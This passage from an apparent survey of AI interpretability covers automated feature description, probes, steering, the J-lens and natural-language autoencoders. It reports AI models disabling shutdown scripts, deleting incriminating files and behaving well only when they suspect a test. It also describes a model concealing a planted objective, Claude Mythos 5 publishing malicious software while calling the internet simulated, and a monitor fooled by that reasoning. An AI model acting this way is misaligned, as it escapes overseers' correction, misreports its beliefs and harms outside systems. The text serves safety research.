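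The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. A human expert who described 100 neurons for comparison spent 3.6 minutes on each, considering only its positive or its negative activations. At that rate, one person would need about 27 working years to describe them all. The automatic descriptions also scored slightly higher than the expert's, 0.61 against 0.55. When Choi and colleagues switched to a simulator that they hadn't trained for the task, the scores fell to 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. Because the scores depend on the simulator, it would be a mistake to measure progress by comparing them with those from 2023.

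### Agents that run experiments

The basic loop uses existing passages, but since 2025 several teams have built agents that write new text to test their own descriptions. The agent in *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined a feature in Qwen3-4B that Neuronpedia, a public database of features, had labelled as English contractions with "n't". It tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the description to "can't".

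Han and colleagues then checked whether a model could use each description to write text that activated the feature. In a late layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the success score rose from 0.12 with Neuronpedia's descriptions to 0.67 with the agent's. In a late layer of Qwen3-4B, it rose only from 0.09 to 0.28. On existing text, the two sets of Qwen descriptions predicted activations almost equally well, at 0.65 and 0.67, so writing new text exposed failures that the usual kind of test had missed. These figures come from only ten features per layer.

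In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) looked at whether better models make better interpreters. Their agent described a feature, revised the description up to four times, and ranked all the versions. A revised version ranked first for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando conclude that such agents will improve as the underlying models do.

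This is weaker evidence than it looks. If the original and its four revisions were all equally good, one of the revisions would rank first 80 percent of the time. By that standard, the two stronger models' revisions were about as good as their first attempts, and GPT-4o mini's were worse. Some individual corrections are more convincing. For example, one feature's first label was about technology and troubleshooting, and the agent worked out that the feature responded mainly to informal French.

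Explaining a circuit is harder, because the agent has to work out what each component contributes to a task. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested this on 84 small transformers whose circuits they already knew. They told the agents which components to study but not what those components did. The best agents put 79 percent of components in the correct one of five categories and correctly described the overall task for 83 percent of circuits. The agents' descriptions of individual components were worse, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1. Each circuit cost between $0.40 and $1.76 to explain.

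The agents usually proposed sensible hypotheses but often tested them poorly. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, yet only 52 percent of its attempts to run code succeeded. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

Khan and colleagues also tried a circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. One agent guessed that a certain attention head carried the third number, but removing the head made no difference. The agent then proposed that the head was a backup, and confirmed this by removing it together with the main head for the third number and another backup. This is the experiment needed in the example of the two lamps, and the agent thought of it without help. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent described 8 of the 10 components correctly. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it described only 1 correctly, although Gemini had written the best explanations of the small transformers. Success on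 small artificial models may therefore be a poor guide to success on real ones, though this evidence comes from only one circuit.

### What it costs to describe the interactions

Consider a model with 1.6 million neurons, three or four times as many as the Llama model that Transluce studied. The number of pairs is

$$\frac{1{,}600{,}000 \times 1{,}599{,}999}{2} \approx 1.28 \text{ trillion}$$

and at Transluce's price the descriptions would cost:

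| What to describe | How many | Cost at 4.6 cents each |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 1.6 million | $74,000 |
| Pairs | 1.3 trillion | $59 billion |
| Groups of three | 680 quadrillion | $31 quadrillion |

Any large AI company can afford to describe the neurons. Even with agents, which cost up to about 90 cents per component in Khan and colleagues' tests, describing the whole model would cost up to roughly $1.4 million. A model can have far more SAE features than neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates that the larger Llama models could need hundreds of millions or even billions of descriptions. But EleutherAI's cheapest method would cost $1,300 for 1.5 million features, so even a billion would cost less than $900,000.

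Cheaper AI doesn't solve the problem of describing pairs of neurons. At EleutherAI's price, about fifty times lower than Transluce's, describing every pair would still cost over $1 billion. Doubling the number of neurons in a model would quadruple the number of pairs to describe. A computer can easily calculate how strongly one neuron feeds directly into another by multiplying the first neuron's output list by the second's input list, but explaining what 1.3 trillion such numbers do is expensive.

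Researchers therefore have to select. Attribution graphs let them do this for one prompt at a time, but people have to group similar features by hand. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model do the grouping. They tested it on 100 questions about capitals that, like the Dallas question, required an intermediate step. The model found a group for that step in 97 of them. They then processed 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text and had another model flag the interesting ones for a person to review.

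Selection saves an enormous amount of money, but it can miss the connection that matters. In the suspect assistant, the connection from "newer version" to "recommend delay" might be inactive on every prompt in the sample. Ranking connections by average strength wouldn't help either, because a connection that matters once in a billion prompts has a tiny average.

The alternative is a theory that covers many interactions at once. In the small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers, the last number and the number being read can combine in $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ ways, but nearly all of the resulting attention follows one rule, which is that larger numbers get more. An AI interpreter could search for such rules in a large model, but whether enough of them exist depends on the model, not on the interpreter's skill.

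### Whether to trust the interpreter

An AI interpreter can get the right answer without examining the model. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it six circuits that researchers had already explained in print. Its answers were competitive with theirs. But when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude directly about one of the circuits, it listed individual attention heads and their functions from memory. GPT-5, which marked the agent's answers, also showed signs of having memorized that circuit.

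To test whether the agent was using its experiments, they mixed noise into the results. Its performance on that circuit held up until the mixture was about 70 percent noise, then fell sharply, so memory alone can't explain its success. The published answers weren't always right either. Researchers had labelled one head as attending to the previous token, but on 150 ordinary passages it attended most to that token only 42 percent of the time.

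Khan and colleagues saw a related problem when they let Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, choose its own procedure. Claude Code intervened on the model for only 15 of 31 circuits. For 4 of the others, it never loaded the model and inferred the task from sample inputs and outputs. Yet it described the tasks as accurately as the agent that had to run experiments. This shortcut would defeat the purpose of examining the suspect assistant, because an interpreter that guessed from honest-looking behaviour would report that the model was honest.

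A company might also have to interpret its newest model with an older, less capable one that it trusts more. This can work for simple descriptions, since recognising what a few passages have in common takes much less ability than the rest of what a model does. Transluce got good results from an explainer no larger than the model it explained. But OpenAI warned that a neuron might represent a concept that people have no word for. An interpreter that lacked the concept would probably describe the neuron using the nearest concept it knew.

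Using the newest model to interpret itself would avoid that gap in ability. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez cites evidence that models trained to explain their own computations do this better than outside models. But the suspect assistant would then be producing the evidence used to judge it. If it mislabelled the ten neurons most relevant to its replacement and described the other 1.6 million correctly, the average score would barely change. A different model with similar training might mislabel the same neurons without intending to deceive. Models used as judges can also favour their own writing, so Khan and colleagues used two judges and kept the lower score.

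The company can depend less on the interpreter because ordinary software measures the activations. If a description implies that "won't" activates a feature, anyone can check by running the model on "won't". An untrusted model could therefore write the descriptions while a person, or a weaker model that the company trusts, chose the tests, though whoever chose them would still have to think of the right ones.

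Tests on new inputs also don't show what a feature does to the output. EleutherAI found a feature that activates on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation with no apparent pattern, but makes "she" and "her" more likely to come next. To check a description of a feature's effect, researchers have to change its activation and see whether the output shifts as predicted. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that scoring descriptions this way can explain features that existing methods miss.

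A more demanding check replaces a model's activations with guesses based only on the descriptions. If the descriptions are complete, the model should behave almost as before. EleutherAI's *Generating text using NL to simulate activations* proposes this check for SAE features. In that case, the SAE's own reconstruction errors add to the errors from the descriptions. Goodfire ran a similar simulation test on neuron descriptions, but only for strong activations.

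Haklay and colleagues suggest a check that needs no descriptions from experts. If an interpreter has grouped two attention heads because they do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model's output. By this measure, the agent's groups did better than random groups but usually worse than the experts'.

None of these checks covers inputs nobody has tried, such as the 20-digit code that unlocks help with forgery. Intervening on one part at a time can also miss backup parts and the combined effects of several parts.

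### Descriptions that nobody can read

Even if a company had a correct description of every part of its assistant, nobody would remember enough of the descriptions to reason about the model as a whole. At ten words each, 1.6 million descriptions would take one person about six months to read full-time, and a billion would take more than 300 years.

People may not need to read every description, just as they use encyclopedias without reading them from cover to cover. An investigator could search for every part of the model connected with being replaced, see which were active when the assistant advised delay, and suppress those to find out whether the advice changed. Choi and colleagues already offer a small version of this, an interface for finding neurons by description and editing them in groups. Barez would judge an explanation by whether it helps an expert notice a mistake, and by that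 standard the number of unread descriptions doesn't matter.

However, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions cover what neurons represent, not how the model makes decisions. Barez similarly objects that a list of concepts leaves out how they combine. An AI system could also describe the important combinations, but the investigator would see only the ones it selected as important.

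The searchable collection seems good enough to count as understanding when the question is about one piece of advice, because the investigator can test the answer by intervening. The collection isn't enough to show that the assistant will never give dishonest advice to avoid replacement. That claim depends on everything the search did not return, and a person who can't read the rest has to trust the interpreter. ARC's explanations may be unreadable too, but an algorithm is supposed to use them to estimate how often the model fails. Millions of English descriptions don't provide such an estimate, even if every one is correct.

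## Reading a model's internal states without taking the whole model apart

A company that can't read millions of descriptions of its assistant's parts could instead look for one thing at a time, such as whether the activations indicate that the model has recognised that it is being tested. Several methods do this while leaving most of the computation unexplained. Some require people to decide in advance what to look for, while others produce words that an investigator can read without knowing what to expect.

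### Probes, steering and representation engineering

Given an activation vector $x$, a probe for deception calculates

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

The part in brackets is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and the logistic function converts it to a value between 0 and 1. Training chooses $w$ and $b$ so that $p$ is high for the deceptive examples and low for the honest ones. In an invented example with three activations, let $x = (2, -1, 0.5)$, $w = (1.5, 0.5, -1)$ and $b = -1$. The sum is $3 - 0.5 - 0.5 - 1 = 1$, so the probe gives a 73 percent probability of deception. The probe that beat SAE features in DeepMind's test on harmful prompts was also linear, but had thousands of weights.

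A high score means only that the activations resemble those from the deceptive examples, perhaps just in their topic. Steering can help to test whether a direction matters to the model, because it changes the activations instead of just reading them. Researchers add a direction $d$, scaled by a number $\alpha$:

$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

A negative $\alpha$ suppresses whatever the direction represents. With $d = (1, 0, 0)$ and $\alpha = -2$, the invented activations become $(0, -1, 0.5)$ and the probe's score falls to 12 percent. The lower score alone wouldn't prove that the model had become more honest, so researchers also have to check what it writes.

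One way to find a direction is to run the model on two prompts that differ in a single respect and subtract one set of activations from the other. Anthropic has done this with "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The difference should point from real towards fictional, though it may also reflect other differences between the two sentences.

In their AI Frontiers article, Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which they call "top-down" because researchers start from a high-level concept, such as honesty, and find the matching pattern across many neurons. Researchers can then monitor, strengthen or weaken that pattern without knowing which circuits produce it. Hendrycks and Hiscott say they have used this to make models more honest, harder to attack, and less able to use potentially dangerous knowledge. Andy Zou, who led the 2023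 work that introduced the approach, argues in the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability* that other kinds of interpretability have had little effect on how people monitor and control current systems.

This approach saves a lot of effort because researchers can collect examples of honest and dishonest text without finding an "honesty circuit." But, as with any probe, someone has to think of the concept first.

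### How the J-lens reads a middle layer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in 2026, introduced a tool that doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, either immediately or later on. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on a prompt and take the vector at one token in a middle layer.
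2. Calculate how a tiny change to each number in that vector would change the final layer's vectors, at the same token and at every later one. The answers form a table of numbers called a Jacobian.
3. Repeat this for many tokens in 1,000 prompts and average the tables. This gives one table, $J_\ell$, for each layer $\ell$.
4. To read a new activation $h$ from that layer, multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the model's usual last step, which converts a vector into a probability for every token.

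In symbols, where $W_U$ is the model's own table for scoring tokens, "norm" rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

The averaging in step 3 is meant to remove associations that depend on a particular prompt. In a prompt that pairs animals with their food, for example, an activation representing a rabbit might raise the score of "carrot". Over 1,000 varied prompts, that link should mostly average out, while the tendency to raise "rabbit" remains. An older tool, the logit lens, skips $J_\ell$ and applies the last step directly to the middle layer. This assumes that all layers represent things in the same way, and the results for earlier layers are often unreadable.

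When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. The J-lens listed words such as "halfway", "done", "thoughts" and "consciousness" until the last few layers, where it listed the next word of the output. Anthropic also reports that "ERROR" appeared when Claude read code containing a bug that nobody had pointed out. In safety tests, the J-lens listed "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's output mentioned neither.

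These readings are incomplete. The basic tool finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The J-lens also misses most of what the model represents. When the researchers suppressed the patterns it does pick up, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex internal reasoning. So the J-lens might reveal a plan the assistant was working through but miss a trained habit of recommending delay.

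Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some of the noise comes from the averaging itself, because certain token positions contribute very noisy values. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, calculates a separate table for each, and combines the tables with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present this result as preliminary.

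### Turning activations into sentences

A list of single words leaves a lot to interpretation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that produces whole paragraphs. Anthropic's introduction for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), presents the method as a response to the problem that experts still have to interpret the outputs of SAEs and attribution graphs.

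A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one word in its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor sees only that description and tries to rebuild the original activation. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description and $R(z)$ the rebuilt version, training reduces the average of

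$$\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

This is the same idea as an SAE, except that the activation has to pass through a paragraph of English instead of a short list of features. If the description leaves out something important, the reconstruction should be worse.

That formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on another Claude model's summaries of text, and then penalise the verbaliser for drifting too far. The reconstructions typically account for 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the activations at the start of the main training, and 60 to 80 percent by the end. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the descriptions probably don't contain a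 code hidden in the choice of words.

However, it does produce false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. The researchers could check only claims about the text the model was given, because there is no independent record of what a model's internal states represent.

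Researchers can partly check a description of a model's activations by editing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. In one test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model along the difference between them. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. This is good evidence that the description captured something the model was using, since the edit did not mention odd numbers. But the model's original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

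NLAs also take a lot of compute. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so applying it to every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Investigators have to choose which parts of a long transcript to examine, whereas a probe can run on all of it.

### How far recognising a test affected Claude Sonnet 4.5

If a model mentions that it may be in a test and then behaves well, its written reasoning doesn't show how it would have behaved if it hadn't suspected a test. When Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, it couldn't rule out that the model's rate of deception was low partly because the model recognised the tests, according to Fortune (2025).

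Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes an attempt to measure this by steering. Researchers chose 14 directions that seemed related to recognising a test. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", and four came from contrasting pairs of prompts. They suppressed one direction at a time, at every token, and reran several sets of scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. In one, the model could delete incriminating files just before a compliance scan.

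| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, without steering | Misbehaved, without steering | Misbehaved, with the most effective steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| General temptations | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often in the general scenarios, but most either didn't increase misbehaviour or raised it to between 1 and 5 percent. To check whether any disturbance would have the same effect, the researchers also suppressed ten random SAE features with equal force, and the model never misbehaved. This is a good control for the ten SAE features among the 14 directions, but a weaker one for the four directions made from prompts, because the researchers hadn't scaled those to the same size.

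So the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. In one scenario, it refused to delete the files and did not mention a test, but it deleted them when the researchers suppressed a direction representing being tested. Still, most of the improvement over its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, seems to have been real. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11 percent of the general scenarios and more than 40 percent of the sabotage ones, both higher than Sonnet 4.5's rates under any of the steering.

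The true effect could be larger than the table shows, because the model may still recognise the test in some other way when one direction is suppressed. It could also be smaller if the steering impaired the model's reasoning or accidentally suppressed something related to ethics. The researchers thought the ethics explanation less likely, since neither the prompt pairs nor the feature labels referred to good or bad behaviour.

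A black-box investigation would have found that the model often mentioned tests and rarely misbehaved when it mentioned them. Investigators could also have rewritten the scenarios to make them more realistic, but the new scenarios would have differed in other ways. Steering changes the model while keeping the scenario the same. Both comparisons are imperfect in different ways, but steering gave Anthropic a rough estimate of an effect that Apollo could only say it couldn't rule out. In its June 2026 assessment of the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

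### Searching for a hidden objective

In the 2025 exercise, teams at Anthropic looked for a hidden objective planted in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its trainers first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 things that all reward models supposedly favour, such as chocolate in recipes. Some could do harm, such as not advising people to see a doctor. The trainers then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

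Amodei does not say how much interpretability tools contributed to the teams' success. In a later version of the exercise, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the investigation to AI agents and varied the agents' tools. All the agents could talk to the model, and some could also use an SAE, an NLA or a search engine for the training data. An agent succeeded if it established that the model knew that its odd habits exploited documented flaws in reward models.

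Agents with an NLA could succeed without access to the training data. The researchers hadn't reliably seen this with earlier tools. Typically, an agent asked the model for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and applied the NLA to the reply. The NLA's descriptions labelled the chocolate as an instance of known reward-model biases. The SAE didn't reliably help. It had features for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

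Agents that could search the training data sometimes didn't need the NLA. Those with access to only the early training documents often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. Agents with access to all the training data did worse because they assumed the problem came from the later stages and mostly searched there. The NLA did help these agents.

Conversation alone, the black-box method, was enough to find many of the odd habits, and the NLA did not significantly increase the number that agents found. It did help explain where the habits came from. That is useful to a company, because someone who knows that the habits all come from a list of supposed reward-model preferences can look for the rest of the list. For a user who needed a doctor, though, finding the harmful habit would matter more than explaining it.

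The test favoured the NLA in one respect, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the suspect model and so had traces of the invented study in its own weights. It may have drawn on those traces as well as on the activation. The clue would be useful to an investigator either way, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence that NLAs can read whatever is in an activation.

### What internals added to the 2026 incident investigations

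In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software to the main public repository for Python code, and 15 outside machines installed it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Investigators wanted to know whether it had actually concluded this or was using it as an excuse to continue.

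An NLA described the model's activations at 234 actions where the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated. At 44 of them (19 percent), the descriptions indicated that the environment was real, although nothing in the surrounding text questioned the simulation. For example, when the model entered a test card number on what it called a simulated payment page, the NLA described a real one. A second tool, which compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word, found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of the relevant token positions, against 8.2 percent in a matched comparison.

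Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements don't match its internal state. That seems right, because NLA descriptions can contain fabrications, and a verbaliser might well describe a realistic payment page as real. The 19 percent figure would be more informative if investigators could compare it with the figure from a similar test in which the internet really was simulated.

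The evidence from black-box methods was stronger. When investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1 percent of its actions. The investigators also replayed the moment when the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged this possibility in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software as originally planned.

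Without access to activations, investigators could still have found that the model interpreted evidence in a biased way and that its professed belief had little influence on its actions. The internal readings supported this conclusion but did not change it. They were slightly more informative about a second model, which had broken into another company's system. This model sometimes said that it would not attack a real target and then argued for continuing. The NLA gave a stable sign of rationalisation in 10 of 210 such replies, and no reliable sign in replies where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

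The incident also showed that monitoring can fail when it relies on a model's written reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a Claude model, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, because the talk of simulation in the reasoning led it to classify them as harmless. When investigators removed the reasoning and left the actions, it flagged about 50 percent. In this case, they improved detection by giving the monitor less text, without looking inside the model.

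### When bad cases are rare

Internal readings seem most useful as alarms, but even a very accurate alarm is usually wrong when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose that one reply in 100,000 is deceptive, and that a probe catches 99 percent of deceptive replies while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of honest ones. In 10 million replies, the results would be:

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| All replies | 100 | 9,999,900 |
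| Flagged by the probe | 99 | about 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged reply is deceptive is therefore

$$\frac{99}{99 + 10{,}000} \approx 1\%$$

The probe is still useful because it cuts the number of replies to examine from 10 million to about 10,100 and misses only one deceptive reply. If a second check were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the probe's, it would flag 98 deceptive replies and about 10 honest ones, so roughly 91 percent of the remaining alarms would be correct. The second check can be slow and expensive because it only has to examine the replies the probe flagged. An NLA might be affordable at this stage, but its false-alarm rate would have to be low, and nobody has measured that rate for claims about deception.

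The company would also struggle to confirm the 99 percent figure, because 10 million replies would contain only about 100 natural examples of deception to test the probe on.

When Anthropic looked for further incidents, it searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. This text filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. A probe with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would have flagged about 481,000 harmless transcripts, far fewer than 9.2 million but still too many for people to read.

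Whether a flag is a false alarm also depends on the setting. Anthropic used probes to score the models' actions in three of the incidents, and the probes flagged more than 40 percent of the turns in each. But the company normally turns off its cybersecurity classifiers during tests like these, because the models are asked to hack and the classifiers would flag it constantly. The classifiers can detect an attack, but that doesn't help much in determining whether the target is permitted.

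All of these readings may also become unreliable if developers train models against them.

### Whether these methods answer the complexity objection

These methods are compatible with the claim that people can't recover a large model's global behaviour from its parts. None of the investigators worked out how Sonnet 4.5 or Mythos 5 would behave on every input. Hendrycks and Hiscott could fairly say that the steering experiment is what they recommended, since the researchers changed broad patterns of activity and observed the effect without tracing any circuits.

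But the results count against broader pessimism about looking inside models. Steering measured something that reading transcripts could not, and the NLA connected habits that had appeared only separately in conversation. The results also make it harder to separate top-down from bottom-up research. Ten of the 14 directions in the steering experiment were SAE features, which come from the decomposition that Hendrycks and Hiscott think will not succeed. An incomplete and partly arbitrary list of features was evidently good enough for choosing which directions to try, because the experiment then tested each direction by its effect.

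NLAs avoid the complexity of the model by using a second model, the verbaliser, that is just as complex. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbaliser is a black box and that nobody can identify which part of an activation led to a given sentence. It might also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Investigators therefore have to judge it mostly by its outputs, like any other language model. A verbaliser copied from a suspect model also has the weakness of any model used to interpret itself. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction, which puts some pressure on it to be informative that ordinary answers lack, but this is a weaker guarantee than the simple arithmetic of a probe.

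Without a full account of the model, what investigators find also depends on where they look. In the search for the hidden objective, the NLA's output mentioned reward models when researchers trained it on a layer just before the middle of the network. When they trained it on a layer two-thirds of the way through, its output described some of the individual habits but never the idea behind them. Someone who examined only the later layer could have concluded that the habits were unrelated.

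## How researchers and laboratories decide how much to rely on interpretability

Most researchers agree that incomplete interpretability tools have produced some useful results and that nobody is close to fully explaining how a large model works. They disagree about what to do next. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team and a researcher at OpenAI published nearly opposite advice within five days of each other.

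### DeepMind's change of direction

DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how a model works, known as ambitious interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team had given up this goal in favour of pragmatic interpretability. The team now tries to solve particular safety problems with whatever methods work and measures its progress on test tasks.

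The team had been disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. SAE errors showed no sign of going away. When researchers disabled one part of a model, other parts often compensated, which made the experiments hard to interpret. Agents that use tools over many steps are also far harder to trace than a model predicting one word. Models had also begun to do things worth studying, such as recognising when they were being tested. Nanda and colleagues don't rule out that full reverse-engineering could succeed with enough time, but they consider it one of several approaches worth trying.

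Under the new approach, researchers begin with a real goal, which the team calls a North Star, such as finding hidden goals in powerful future models. Nobody can work on those models yet, so the researchers choose a task they can check today. For example, one group trains a hidden goal into a current model, and a second group that doesn't know what it is tries to find it. To imitate a future in which people can't judge a model's outputs, the second group could agree not to read the current model's outputs and to show them only to a weaker model.

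A test task is useful if success on it would change researchers' minds about whether a method can achieve the real goal. On a poorly chosen task, a lie detector that only flags when a model writes "I should lie now" could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception.

The team learned this from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it spent much of 2024 improving. The researchers learned what SAEs were good for from the test on harmful prompts, not from lower reconstruction errors. They still think SAEs are good for discovering things nobody thought to look for. But when they already know what they are looking for, they would rather build a dataset for it.

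They also tell researchers to try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and comply. When the team added that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied, so the researchers didn't investigate further. Palisade, another research group, found in follow-up work that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so confusion may not explain their behaviour.

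This investigation didn't need interpretability, but it was easy because Gemini's reasoning was informative. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less informative than its predecessor's, so a team that follows the same rule with later models may have to use interpretability more often.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, replied four days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He gives two main reasons for continuing to pursue full understanding and stresses that he speaks only for himself.

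Gao compares pragmatic research to debugging a program by making it print out a few values. Each experiment reveals little, and the overall picture may be misleading. A debugger, which lets programmers inspect the program as it runs, often shows them that they had unknowingly made wrong assumptions. Gao expects full understanding of a model to help in the same way when behavioural tests can't settle a question, such as whether the model is scheming.

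His other reason is that future AI will probably be very different from today's models. If nobody knows why a safety method works, they can't tell when it will stop working. For example, a direction that suppresses test recognition in one model might have no effect in a model with a new design. Someone who understood why it had worked would have a better chance of predicting this.

Gao also thinks ambitious research has good measures of progress. One is to replace activations with guesses based on an explanation, as Goodfire later did to test its neuron descriptions. Every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest measures he can think of, so researchers use weaker ones and gradually make them stricter.

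As evidence of progress, he cites a circuit that other researchers published in 2022. It had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and the researchers didn't try to explain the MLPs. His team's sparse models do tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He admits the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trained new models to be simple instead of explaining an existing one. His next target is an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, and he hopes researchers would learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Even GPT-2 is far less capable than current commercial models.

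A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that people can ever fully understand a model. The commenter argued that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in it changes the answer. The commenter also asked why Gao's approach shouldn't be called pragmatic interpretability if Gao would settle for more reliable answers. The commenter still wanted ambitious research to continue, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to future systems that are very different from today's.

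Another commenter offered a better argument for Gao's side. If developers use a deception probe to decide how to train a model, they may end up with a model that deceives without the probe detecting it. Someone who understood the cause of the deception could try to remove that cause directly. This seems right in principle, but it requires an understanding of deception that nobody has yet.

### Anthropic's new priorities

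Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 shows that Anthropic has moved in DeepMind's direction. Its interpretability team now concentrates on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing how models think at different levels of abstraction.

His reasons are mostly about what the company needs. Claude models have attacked real systems, so Anthropic has to find out why and tell the public. Those investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The company also wants to catch misbehaviour during training and use, and it worries that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less over time. DeepMind's team, by contrast, emphasised its disappointment with earlier methods.

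The methods may not be ready to meet these needs. According to Sina's *深度解读｜Anthropic可解释性研究转向* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the update, Anthropic considers monitoring of internal activations too unreliable to be its main defence, but useful for catching problems that other monitors miss. The commentary also reports that AI research agents have made early progress in locating the parts of models involved in some alignment problems.

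The two teams also work differently. Nanda and colleagues give exploratory projects about two weeks before asking whether the findings help with a test task. Lindsey prefers to experiment freely and use such tasks to check the result at the end. His team's work on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when they wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. In another project, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?" before finding a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent its usual character. DeepMind's researchers accept that setting a task from the start might have prevented that discovery. They think the looser approach suits Lindsey's team because it has good judgement and early access to new models, where there is plenty to find.

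OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Goodfire is evidence of demand for interpretability, but it is weaker evidence that the methods work, because companies also pay for research that they only hope will succeed.

### The critics

Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that other methods can probably do better at anything interpretability is used for. If DeepMind announced that it had found deception in a GPT model, he writes, it would most likely have done so by ordinary prompting. He also objects that researchers have mostly used interpretability to explain things they had already discovered in other ways.

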